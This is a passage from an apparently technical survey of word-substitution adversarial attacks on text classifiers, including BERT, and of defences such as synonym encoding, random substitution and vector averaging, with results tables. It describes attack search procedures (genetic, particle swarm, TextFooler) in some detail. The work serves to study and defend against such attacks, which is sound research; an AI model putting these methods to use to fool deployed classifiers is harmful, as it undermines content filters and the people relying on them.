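Zang and colleagues found substitutes by matching sememes, the units of meaning in HowNet. They found an average of 13.9 substitutes per word on IMDB, compared with 3.6 using WordNet and 3.4 using Alzantot and colleagues' method. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", but HowNet gives about 60 substitutes, including "cake", "cheese" and "ham". Many of these are other foods rather than synonyms, and a defender's synonym list is unlikely to contain them.

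The search method is particle swarm optimisation, which starts here with 60 copies of the text, each with one random substitution. The program scores versions by the probability of the wrong label and records the best one each copy has reached, as well as the best overall. In each round, a copy may take over words from its own best version and then from the overall best. The chance of moving towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, while the chance of moving towards the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the copies explore separately at first and gather around the best solution later. Random new substitutions keep the search from settling too early on one solution, and they become rarer the more a copy differs from the original text.

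Zang and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same models and discarded any text with more than a quarter of its words changed. The table gives success rates in per cent on IMDB reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and inference pairs.

| Attack | BiLSTM: reviews | BiLSTM: sentences | BiLSTM: inference | BERT: reviews | BERT: sentences | BERT: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
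| PWWS | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

Both the larger list and the better search raise the attack's success rate. With the same simple search as PWWS, the success rate against BERT on review sentences was 56.2% using counter-fitted neighbours, 64.6% using WordNet and 74.8% using HowNet. Switching to the particle swarm search with WordNet raised the rate from 64.6% to 80.9%.

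Some of these successes are not valid attacks. Human judges gave the original label to 72.0% of the sentences altered to fool BERT, compared with 90.0% of unaltered ones. The other two attacks did about as badly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

The experiments also showed that replayed attacks were weaker than direct ones. BERT correctly labelled 75.8% of the IMDB reviews that the particle swarm had altered to fool the BiLSTM. When the same attack targeted BERT itself, it succeeded 98.7% of the time.

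### Later attacks from the same sources

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that again uses counter-fitted vectors. It ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, then considers up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as replacements. A replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word and keep the meaning of the whole sentence similar. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, and a CNN's from 89.2% to zero.

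Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the model's confidence scores. Their program randomly swaps words for ones among their 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours until the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the label wrong, and uses a genetic algorithm to bring the text closer in meaning to the original.

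Recent work still uses word vectors to find synonyms. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, again pair a genetic algorithm with GloVe vectors, and *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified robustness, defines a word's synonyms as its nearest vectors within a set distance. However, *SemRoDe* (2024) reports that substitutions from counter-fitted vectors and those from WordNet overlap by only 1.6%, so a defence fitted to one list may miss most of the other.

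### Can the defender simply use the attacker's vectors?

The genetic attack took its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, while the classifier it targeted used ordinary GloVe vectors. A defender could try to remove this mismatch by giving the classifier the counter-fitted vectors too.

There is a good argument for expecting this to help. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of a swap from $w$ to $w'$ on the classifier's training error $J$ as

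$$(v(w') - v(w)) \cdot \nabla_{v(w)} J$$

The error rises fastest when the word's vector moves in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_{v(w)} J$. For a given gradient, halving the distance between two synonyms halves the estimated increase in error from swapping them. The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly and that the other words stay fixed. Roth and colleagues doubt that either assumption usually holds, but note that attacks based on the estimate usually succeed anyway.

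If the classifier uses exactly the vectors that define the genetic attack's synonym sets, no allowed swap moves a word's vector by more than 0.5. If the classifier also averages the word vectors in a review, and the attacker may change a fifth of the words, as Alzantot and colleagues allowed on IMDB, the average can move by at most 0.1. Whether that shift is harmless depends on how far apart the averages of positive and negative reviews are, which has to be measured experimentally.

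*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* reports one such experiment. Its proof method encloses the vectors of a word's synonyms in a box and tracks the box through the network, so closer synonyms give a smaller box and an easier proof. Replacing ordinary GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, with no other change to training, raised the number of examples it could verify against a single swap by up to 33.2%. Easier proofs alone could explain that increase, but for a classifier trained with the boxes, accuracy under an exhaustive check of all allowed swaps also rose, so that model did become more robust.

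The test conditions favoured the defender because the allowed swaps came from PPDB, which also supplied the synonyms for counter-fitting. No one appears to have published a comparable test of retrofitted vectors or ConceptNet Numberbatch, or any test of counter-fitted vectors as a drop-in replacement under the genetic, PWWS or particle swarm attacks.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) report the nearest result in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. An ordinary LSTM initialized with their word vectors reached 73.4% robust accuracy, compared with 7.9% for an undefended model. However, they had learned those vectors by training another classifier against simulated synonym swaps. The result shows that an embedding can transfer robustness from one model to another, but not that fitting an embedding to a lexical graph is enough to create it.

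### How far an input can move

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measured robustness as a distance rather than as accuracy. The maximal safe radius of a text is the largest $\epsilon$ such that moving the vectors of the chosen words by up to $\epsilon$, in any direction, never changes the label. Computing it exactly is impractical for real networks, so they computed lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they enclosed the network's possible outputs between linear functions and looked for the largest region in which the label provably stays the same. For the upper bound, they searched for a real word that changes the label when substituted and took its distance from the original word.

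La Malfa and colleagues compared ordinary and counter-fitted vectors on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. The network learned the "Keras" vectors from the classification task alone, and GloVeTwitter is a version of GloVe built from tweets. They trained both CNNs and LSTMs but do not specify which produced these figures. They scaled every coordinate to a range of 1, so a lower bound of 0.145 means that each coordinate of a word's vector can move by 14.5% of its range.

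| Vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, counter-fitted | Lower bound, ordinary | Lower bound, counter-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 5 | 41.4% | 46.4% | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| Keras | 10 | 49.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| Keras | 25 | 58.5% | 59.7% | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Keras | 50 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Keras | 100 | 77.9% | 80.7% | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| GloVe | 50 | 89.2% | 87.9% | 0.040 | 0.043 |
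| GloVe | 100 | 90.1% | 88.7% | 0.027 | not computed |
| GloVeTwitter | 25 | 84.8% | 84.6% | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| GloVeTwitter | 50 | 87.7% | 86.6% | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| GloVeTwitter | 100 | 83.3% | 88.3% | 0.019 | 0.026 |

La Malfa and colleagues describe the gain as up to twofold for low-dimensional vectors. It was twofold with five dimensions and more than threefold with ten, but those two classifiers were correct at most about half the time, so few people would want to protect them from attacks. Among the more accurate models, the bound barely rose for 50-dimensional GloVe and fell by a third for 50-dimensional GloVeTwitter. The calculation for 100-dimensional GloVe was too demanding to finish. The bounds also varied widely between measurements, with a standard deviation about as large as the average for the smallest Keras vectors.

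The pattern was the same when five words could be swapped at once. The bound for five-dimensional Keras vectors rose from 0.014 to 0.030, while the bound for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors stayed at 0.008.

A higher lower bound is also weak evidence of a safer classifier. For ordinary 50-dimensional GloVe on AG News, the average lower bound was 0.5% of the embedding's diameter and the average upper bound was 89.8%, so the true radius could be almost anywhere between them. Counter-fitting may have made a higher lower bound easier to prove without changing the true radius. The radius also has to be compared with the distance to a word's synonyms, which counter-fitting changes too, so a smaller radius could be an improvement if that distance shrank by more.

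The focus on small embeddings matters because robustness fell steeply as the number of dimensions grew. On sentences from film reviews, the lower bound for Keras vectors dropped from 27.8% of the diameter in five dimensions to 0.2% in 100. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) likewise found a very strong correlation between a model's dimensionality and the success of attacks. The models targeted by the genetic attack used GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions, well above the sizes where counter-fitting helped most.

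### How training can undo the fitting

Training on the task may undo a well-fitted embedding. Unless the designer freezes the embedding table, this training adjusts the word vectors along with the rest of the network, and its objective rewards only correct labels, without the terms that pulled synonyms together. Dong and colleagues note that word vectors change frequently during training, so a defence that relies on their positions has to keep recomputing them.

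Rare synonyms are the most vulnerable, because in ordinary gradient training a text changes only the vectors of the words it contains. In the earlier example, the retrofitted values were 1.27 for "superb", 0.93 for "splendid" and 0.2 for "awful". If "superb" is common in the training texts, "awful" is rare and "splendid" never occurs, training might raise "superb" by 0.5 and hardly move "awful". The boundary halfway between them then rises from 0.73 to 0.98, which puts "splendid" on the negative side. Replacing "superb" with "splendid" now changes the prediction again, although it didn't when training began.

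Training can also bring synonyms together. La Malfa and colleagues observed that vectors learned only from a sentiment task capture little besides whether a word is positive or negative, so "good" ends up near "nice". On IMDB, such vectors had a higher lower bound than GloVe vectors. This helps only with words that appear often enough in the training texts for the network to learn their polarity, and an attacker can choose rarer ones.

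Freezing the embedding keeps the fitted distances but prevents the vectors from adapting to the task. Later layers can still magnify the difference between two synonyms unless their vectors are identical.

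## Giving every synonym one code, 2019 to 2021

A classifier can't magnify the distance between two synonyms if that distance is zero. Retrofitting approaches this limit as its links get stronger. For two linked words with no other neighbours, a link weight of $\beta$ reduces their original distance $d_0$ to

$$d = \frac{d_0}{1 + 2\beta}$$

A weight of 100 leaves about half a per cent of the distance between synonyms. Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, removed it entirely. Their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) replaces each word in a group of synonyms with a single representative, called the code, before the classifier looks up any vectors, so words with the same code have the same vector.

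The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) is based on the hypothesis that attacks succeed because of gaps in the training data. Every training text has many close variants that the classifier has never seen, and it mislabels some of them. More labelled texts would fill the gaps, but labelling is expensive, so SEM maps the variants onto one text instead.

### The encoder

Let $\mathrm{Syn}(w, \delta, k)$ be the $k$ words nearest to $w$, or fewer if fewer lie within a distance $\delta$. The distances come from counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, set $k$ to 10 and $\delta$ to 0.5, and build the encoder as follows:

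1. Mark every word in the vocabulary as uncoded, and sort the words by frequency.
2. Take the next word $w$. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. If any word in $\mathrm{Syn}(w, \delta, k)$ has a code, give $w$ the code of the closest such word.
4. If none has a code, make $w$ its own code.
5. Give $w$'s code to every word in $\mathrm{Syn}(w, \delta, k)$ that is still uncoded, then return to step 2.

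A word's code never changes once assigned. But codes can spread beyond the original word's neighbours, because a word that receives a code in step 3 passes it on in step 5. Words that receive a code in step 5 don't pass it on, because the program skips them. An independent implementation, DAI Lab's `fibber.defense_strategies.sem_strategy` module, counts the frequencies on the training set and has the same default values for $k$ and $\delta$.

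The finished encoder is a fixed dictionary applied to each text before it reaches the classifier. The designer encodes the training texts, trains the classifier on them as usual, and encodes every later text with the same dictionary. The method needs no extra data and no change to the network.

Suppose "superb" and "splendid" are 0.3 apart in the counter-fitted space, neither has any other synonyms, and "superb" comes first in the sorted list. No neighbour of "superb" has a code yet, so "superb" becomes its own code, and "splendid" receives the same one. The classifier looks up 1.6 for both words and gives both a score of +0.6. Further training can move that vector but can't separate the two words, because both reach the classifier as the same code.

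If "splendid" comes first, both it and "superb" take its vector, 0.6, and the old classifier gets both wrong. The classifier therefore has to train on the encoder's output. The encoder replaces every "superb" in the training texts with "splendid", so a boundary halfway between "splendid" and "awful" falls at 0.4, and both words of praise are on the correct side.

SEM could in this way stop a real attack that changed "a unique masterpiece" to "a sole masterpiece". That one swap moved a classifier from 99.7% confidence in "positive" to 86.2% in "negative". But the same synonym lists also contain pairs that differ in meaning. In another review, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues replaced "a warm and enjoyable experience" with "a tepid and enjoyable experience". An encoder that gives "warm" and "tepid" one code blocks this swap, but it also hides a difference between praise and complaint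 from the classifier.

### Accuracy with and without attacks

The main tests used IMDB reviews, AG News articles, and Yahoo! Answers questions in ten topics. Wang and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 texts from each dataset: the genetic attack, PWWS, and a greedy search that repeatedly makes the swap that most lowers the probability of the true label. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. "Box training" is the certified method of Jia and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues did not apply to BERT.

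| Texts | Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, SEM | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, box training | Attacked, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 88.7% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 2.2% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 88.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.3% | 89.5% | 24.5% | – | 89.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 92.3% | 89.7% | 36.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
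| AG News | LSTM | 92.6% | 90.9% | 29.0% | 76.5% | 85.0% |
| AG News | BiLSTM | 92.5% | 91.4% | 29.0% | 75.5% | 87.0% |
| AG News | BERT | 94.6% | 94.1% | 58.5% | – | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! | CNN | 68.4% | 65.8% | 10.3% | 61.0% | 49.4% |
| Yahoo! | LSTM | 71.6% | 69.0% | 15.8% | 30.0% | 48.6% |
| Yahoo! | BiLSTM | 72.3% | 70.2% | 13.0% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| Yahoo! | BERT | 77.7% | 76.2% | 15.7% | – | 66.4% |

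SEM lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 30 to 70. Enlarging the training set by a tenth with attacked texts helped much less, raising the LSTM's worst score on IMDB from 2.2% to 3.6%. Box training did better than SEM on all three CNNs but lowered clean accuracy more, by up to 20 points. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 200 texts a robust accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

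The BERT result on IMDB looks almost too good, since none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The test conditions favoured the defence, because all the attacks in the 2019 description, including PWWS, draw their replacements from the same $\mathrm{Syn}$ sets that the encoder merges. Yang and colleagues note that SEM's own tests also allowed only four candidates per word. With up to eight, they later measured 72.3% accuracy for BERT with SEM on IMDB under PWWS.

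Some attacks may also have failed because their search stalled. If most single swaps leave the encoded text unchanged, an attacker who tries one swap at a time can't tell which to try next. Wang, Jin and He observed this with the genetic attack, which often left words unchanged because the first replacement didn't help. On IMDB, it changed 9.3% of the words when attacking an undefended CNN, but 4.3% when attacking one defended by SEM.

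Their 2019 paper includes a modified genetic attack that can replace the word at one position several times, each time with a synonym of the current word. It can therefore move along a chain of synonyms and out of the original word's cluster. An LSTM with SEM scored 66.2% on Yahoo! Answers under the original genetic attack and 53.3% under the modified one. On IMDB it scored 77.0% and 71.2%. Part of the difference may come from the wider choice of words, since a synonym of a synonym can be well outside the original list. However, 35 volunteers labelled texts from both attacks with 88% to 89% accuracy.

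### Transferred attacks and the two limits

Wang and colleagues also altered AG News texts to fool one undefended model, then tested other models on them. Undefended LSTMs and BiLSTMs labelled between 67.5% and 84.0% of these texts correctly, depending on the attack and the model it had targeted. With SEM, the range was 89.5% to 91.5%, about the same as accuracy on unaltered texts. Attacking the LSTM with SEM directly lowered its accuracy to 85.0%, so texts made to fool another model were again the easier test.

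SEM did not help BERT on texts altered to fool the other models. BERT scored between 90.5% and 93.5% on these texts without a defense, and between 90.5% and 91.0% with SEM. The texts rarely fooled undefended BERT, so SEM had few errors to correct and only reduced accuracy, as it does on unaltered texts. BERT trained on some attacked texts scored highest, at 94.5% or more.

To choose $\delta$ and $k$, Wang, Jin and He varied each on IMDB. As $\delta$ grew from zero, where the encoder does nothing, robust accuracy rose quickly to a peak at 0.5 and then declined slowly. They tried $k$ from 5 to 15 and found a similar peak at 10. Clean accuracy fell slightly as either limit increased. They attribute the peaks to low limits leaving some synonyms with different codes and high limits merging words that aren't synonyms.

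The best $\delta$ probably depends on the attacker as well. Alzantot and colleagues also used a radius of 0.5 for the genetic attack, and merging words that an attack would never use doesn't help the encoder resist it. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's radius can't tune $\delta$ this way.

### One word, one cluster

SEM gives each word exactly one code, but a word with several meanings belongs to several groups of synonyms. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with "substantial", which appears in two synonym sets whose other members are related but not synonymous. SEM assigns the word to one of these sets and loses its link to the other.

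The code such a word receives depends on the order in which the program visits the words. Suppose four words lie on a line in the counter-fitted space, with "considerable" at 0, "substantial" at 0.4, "sturdy" at 0.8 and "solid" at 1.2. With $\delta$ at 0.5, each word is a synonym only of the words next to it. If the program visits "considerable" and then "solid", it gives "substantial" the same code as "considerable", and "sturdy" the same code as "solid". An attacker can still change the encoded text by replacing "substantial" with "sturdy", even though the two words are synonyms.

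If the program instead visits "sturdy" straight after "considerable", it gives "sturdy" the code that "substantial" already has, then gives the same code to "solid". All four words share a code, so swapping one for another has no effect. But the classifier can no longer distinguish "considerable" from "solid", which are 1.2 apart, more than twice the permitted distance.

To block every swap on the list, every two linked words must share a code, so all words connected by a chain of links must share one too. A defender choosing clusters must therefore either cut some chains, which leaves swaps open at the cuts, or keep the chains whole and lose the distinctions between their words. Retrofitting has the same limit, because as the link weights grow without bound, every connected group of words collapses to a single point.

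Chains form because synonymy is usually partial. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) defines near-synonyms as words that share at least one WordNet synset and absolute synonyms as words that share all of them. Two absolute synonyms of the same word are also absolute synonyms of each other, so they form separate groups. Near-synonyms can instead form chains, as when "leaf" connects "foliage" with "folio", which are not near-synonyms of each other. Merging only absolute synonyms would be safe, but it would leave most of the attacker's swaps available.

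The same difficulty arises in other language software. *Unsupervised Methods for Determining Object and Relation Synonyms on the Web* (2014) describes two alternatives to a single cluster per word. One gives each word a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the other assigns each occurrence to a cluster according to its context. An encoder using the second method could give "substantial" different codes in "a substantial sum" and "a substantial door". But the attacker can also edit the context, and might change a word's code by replacing its neighbours.

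Wang, Jin and He acknowledged in 2019 that the visiting order can split a group of synonyms, but they expected this to do little harm. They argued that replacing one word with a synonym usually leaves the label unchanged, and that a less predictable encoding might be harder to attack. The first argument is weak because an attacker searches for the exceptions, and replacing "unique" with "sole" changed the label by itself. The 2021 version sorts the words by frequency, which makes the result reproducible, but each word still gets one code.

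### Random Substitution Encoding

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, raised a second objection. SEM trains the classifier on only one encoded version of each text, so the region around that text in which the classifier answers correctly may remain small. The encoder might then map an altered text to a point outside that region, where the classifier still answers incorrectly.

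This can happen only if the old word and the new one have different codes. If they share a code, the swap changes neither the encoded text nor the label. The objection therefore applies to swaps across a cut in a chain, and to synonyms on the attacker's list but not the encoder's. It explains why such swaps do damage, and is a reason to train the classifier to tolerate them.

Random Substitution Encoding (RSE) does this without clusters. Each time a text comes up in training, the program picks a random substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum, selects that share of the words at random, and replaces each with a randomly chosen synonym. The classifier trains on the altered text with the original label. Over repeated passes, it gets many variants of each text, although the number of texts per pass stays the same. New texts also go through a random substitution before the classifier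 labels them.

RSE sometimes replaces common words with rare synonyms such as "splendid", so it also trains the vectors of those synonyms. It can replace a word that has several meanings with synonyms from any of the word's groups. As a result, some training texts contain synonyms for the wrong sense but keep labels that were correct for the original wording.

Wang and Wang tested RSE on 1,000 texts from each of the same three datasets, using an LSTM, a BiLSTM and a CNN. They used three attacks, including a version of PWWS that doesn't replace names, and compared RSE with undefended models and models trained on attacked texts. RSE had the highest accuracy under attack in 26 of 27 comparisons. For the CNN on IMDB, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 13.5% to 81.2% and accuracy on unattacked texts from 87.6% to 87.8%. Across all nine models, the change in accuracy on unattacked texts ranged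 from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 2.4.

PWWS also had to change more words. On Yahoo! Answers, it replaced 10.3% of the words when attacking an undefended LSTM and 16.1% when attacking one with RSE. More replacements make an altered text easier for a person to notice.

### Comparing the two methods

The comparison with SEM is less reliable. SEM's code was not yet public, so Wang and Wang copied its scores from the 2019 preprint and said the experimental settings were the same. They reported that RSE was about 5 to 10 points more accurate than SEM on average under PWWS. The table below shows robust accuracy under PWWS, using SEM's 2021 scores instead and adding the undefended models from each set of tests.

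| Texts | Classifier | Undefended, SEM tests | SEM | Undefended, RSE tests | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 2.2% | 77.3% | 26.3% | 82.2% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 1.8% | 76.1% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| IMDB | CNN | 4.4% | 71.1% | 13.5% | 81.2% |
| AG News | LSTM | 30.0% | 86.5% | 63.0% | 84.2% |
| AG News | BiLSTM | 29.0% | 87.5% | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 37.5% | 80.5% | 67.5% | 89.9% |
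| Yahoo! | LSTM | 21.1% | 54.9% | 29.1% | 64.3% |
| Yahoo! | BiLSTM | 17.3% | 57.2% | 26.3% | 64.6% |
| Yahoo! | CNN | 10.3% | 52.6% | 28.8% | 62.6% |

RSE still has the higher score in eight of the nine rows. But in every row, PWWS also did less damage to the undefended models in Wang and Wang's tests, by as much as 41 points. Either their attack was weaker or their models were more robust, and both would favour RSE. The models did differ; for example, Wang and Wang's LSTMs used 100-dimensional vectors, while the models in SEM's tests used 300-dimensional ones.

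The 2021 results also weaken one of Wang and Wang's main examples. In the preprint, a CNN with SEM lost 21.1 points to PWWS on AG News, a loss they called unacceptable, but in the later version it lost 9.2. The LSTM and BiLSTM with SEM lost 4.4 and 3.9 points on that dataset, while the same kinds of model with RSE lost 8.7 and 5.8.

SEM always gives the same text the same label, whereas RSE may not. If RSE mislabels a text on 5% of runs, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the wrong label at least once. RSE's randomness also adds noise to the scores that guide an attack. PWWS, for example, may choose badly if it measures each candidate word's effect only once. An adaptive attacker could average repeated measurements, but Wang and Wang don't report testing this.

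Wang and He, who had worked on SEM, later adopted random replacement themselves. With Xiong, they reasoned in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) that the replacements in an attacked text work in combination, so further random changes should disrupt them. They first hid random words in 1,000 AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a CNN. Hiding 40% of the words restored the correct label for half the texts, and swapping in random synonyms worked better.

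Their method makes 25 random versions of each text and adds up the classifier's outputs. If the label with the highest total differs from the one the classifier gives the text as received, the program flags the text as an attack and returns the new label. Combining 25 versions makes the result less variable than using just one. For instance, if each version independently had a 30% chance of getting the wrong label, a simple majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The method works with an existing classifier without retraining, but the classifier has to run 26 times for every text.

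## Averaging and mixing synonym vectors, 2020 to 2021

SEM must assign each word to one group of synonyms. Blending vectors removes this restriction, because a word with several meanings can contribute to the blends of all its synonyms. Some researchers averaged synonym vectors in the input to an already trained classifier, while others trained classifiers on mixtures of these vectors from the start.

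### A vote over five averaged copies

Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks*, proposed a defence that works on an existing classifier without retraining. It has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. For each word $x_i$, insert, delete or change a letter so that the classifier no longer recognises it, and measure how far the classifier's score $F$ drops: $R(x_i) = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ garbled})$.
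2. Take the five most important words and fetch all the synonyms of each from WordNet. If a word has none, move on to the next most important one.
3. Replace the vector of an important word with the average of its $m$ synonyms' vectors, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v(s_j)$.
4. Do this separately for each of the five words, which gives five copies of the text with one changed vector each. Classify all five and return the most common label.

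The average IMDB review has 262 words, so the ranking takes about 263 runs of the classifier and the vote another five.

Alshemali and Kalita tested the defence on 1,280 AG News articles and 1,280 IMDB reviews. They used neural networks, a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a single boundary, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. BERT classified the articles, and the other models classified the reviews. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

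| Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Genetic, undefended | Genetic, defended | PWWS, undefended | PWWS, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 76.50 | 80.00 | 35.00 | 74.20 | 24.60 | 68.00 |
| Bi-LSTM | 73.44 | 78.90 | 23.50 | 72.70 | 5.07 | 67.20 |
| SVM | 88.28 | 92.35 | 60.00 | 76.10 | 55.00 | 74.15 |
| XGBoost | 85.15 | 89.93 | 49.61 | 70.00 | 40.94 | 66.41 |
| BERT | 65.56 | 68.00 | 35.00 | 58.60 | 30.00 | 59.61 |

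The largest gain was for the Bi-LSTM under the PWWS attack, where accuracy rose from 5.07% to 67.20%. Clean accuracy also rose for every model, by 2.4 to 5.5 points, whereas SEM lowered it. All the differences were statistically significant, but something other than the averaging may have caused them.

### What averaging does to distances

Suppose $n$ words are all synonyms of one another, and let $s$ be the sum of their vectors. Replacing each word's vector with the average of the others gives

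$$v'_i = \frac{s - v_i}{n-1}, \qquad v'_i - v'_j = -\frac{v_i - v_j}{n-1}$$

The distance between any two of the words shrinks by a factor of $n-1$, and the minus sign reverses the direction from one word to the other.

With two words the factor is 1, so averaging only swaps their positions. If "superb" is at 1.6 and "splendid" at 0.6, averaging puts "superb" at 0.6 and "splendid" at 1.6. A classifier with its boundary at 1.0 now gets "splendid" right and "superb" wrong, so replacing "splendid" with "superb" is as harmful as the reverse substitution was before.

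The important words in Alshemali and Kalita's reviews had 2.15 synonyms on average, and most had two or three. If a word's synonyms are all synonyms of one another, averaging halves the distances between the vectors in the group when the word has two synonyms, and cuts them to a third when it has three. Retrofitting also cuts the distance between an isolated pair of linked words to a third.

Including the word itself in the average would reduce the distances to zero, because every word in the group would get the same vector, $s/n$. The result would be like SEM's, except that the words would share the group's average instead of one representative's vector.

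Real synonym lists also contain chains, in which averaging can fail to bring some synonyms any closer together. In the earlier example, "considerable" is at 0, "substantial" at 0.4, "sturdy" at 0.8 and "solid" at 1.2, and each word is a synonym only of its immediate neighbours. The average for "substantial" is 0.4 and the average for "sturdy" is 0.8, so those two words stay exactly as far apart as they were, even if each word is included in its own average. Such chains are likely because the defence collects WordNet synonyms from all of a word's senses.

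### How much of the recovery comes from averaging

Each of the five copies has only one averaged vector, so it can reverse at most one swap. When Ren and colleagues attacked their own CNN, PWWS changed 3.8% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about ten words in a review of average length. If the attack changed a similar number here, no copy could reverse more than about a tenth of the swaps, yet the defence restored most of the lost accuracy.

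The likely explanation is that most attacks only barely succeed. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ADDMU* that a typical attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered text just past the classifier's decision boundary. The wrong label is then only slightly more probable than the right one, so a small disturbance can reverse the result.

The ranking step makes a reversal more likely. If $F$ is the probability of the current label, the top-ranked words are those that support that label most. In an attacked text the current label is wrong, so changing these words tends to weaken the wrong label, whether the replacement vector is an average of synonyms or something unrelated. Alshemali and Kalita don't report a control that replaces the words with random vectors or deletes them.

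Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, tried something close to that control. They split each IMDB review into sentences, copied each sentence seven times, and made five random changes to each copy. A change could be a spelling correction, a WordNet synonym or a deleted word. A majority vote over all the copies decided the label. Without any averaging of vectors, accuracy rose from 0% to 81.8% on reviews altered by PWWS and from 1% to 83.2% on reviews altered by TextFooler. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 80% without the defence.

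This supports the idea that disturbing the text accounts for much of the recovery, but each attack supplied at most 100 reviews, and voting by sentence is itself a large change to the classifier. Swenor and Kalita attacked a BERT model trained on IMDB but ran the defence with a ready-made sentiment classifier from Hugging Face. If that was a different model, it might have classified some of the altered reviews correctly even without the defence.

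Alshemali and Kalita also appear to have generated their adversarial texts by attacking the undefended models and applied the defence afterwards, which favours averaging. For example, if PWWS replaces "superb" with "splendid", and "superb" is the only synonym WordNet lists for "splendid", the defence gives "splendid" the vector of "superb" and restores the original input exactly. An adaptive attacker would see that this swap had failed and try another.

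Such an attacker would have to change the label in most of the copies, and each attempt would take about 268 classifier runs on an average review. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible, and making the classifier more confident in the wrong label needn't make the text much worse. Yin and colleagues continued several attacks until the wrong label had a probability of at least 90%. On film-review sentences, human ratings of how well the altered text kept its meaning fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on a five-point scale. However, a leading program for detecting attacked texts now scored below random guessing on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

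The defence recovered more accuracy under PWWS than under the genetic attack, mainly because PWWS had lowered accuracy more. Four of the five defended models were still more accurate under the genetic attack. Alshemali and Kalita suggest instead that the gain was larger because PWWS, like the defence, uses WordNet.

The baselines are also weak. BERT scored 65.56% on unaltered AG News articles, while Wang and colleagues reported 94.6% for BERT in their tests of SEM. In *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), even a model that only averages the word vectors reaches 90.6%. Alshemali and Kalita give the average length of an AG News article as 278.6 words, but Zhou and colleagues give 43, so the two teams may have prepared the data differently. On IMDB, the CNN and Bi-LSTM were about 10 points less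 accurate than the same kinds of model in the original PWWS tests, and less accurate than the SVM. A poorly trained model may leave more texts near its decision boundary, where there are more errors that a vote over disturbed copies could correct. That could also explain why clean accuracy rose.

### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

A classifier that receives averaged vectors only at test time has never learned to handle them. Zhou and colleagues used blends in training as well. Their method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), samples vectors from each word's convex hull, which consists of all the weighted averages of the word's vector and its synonyms' vectors. If $S(x_i)$ includes the word itself, the sampled vector is

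$$\nu(x_i) = \sum_{x_j \in S(x_i)} \beta_j \, v(x_j), \qquad \beta \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces random weights $\beta_j$ that are never negative and add up to 1. When its parameters $\alpha_j$ are near zero, almost all the weight falls on a single word, which amounts to an ordinary synonym swap. When they all equal 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the result approaches the plain average of the whole set as the parameters grow without limit.

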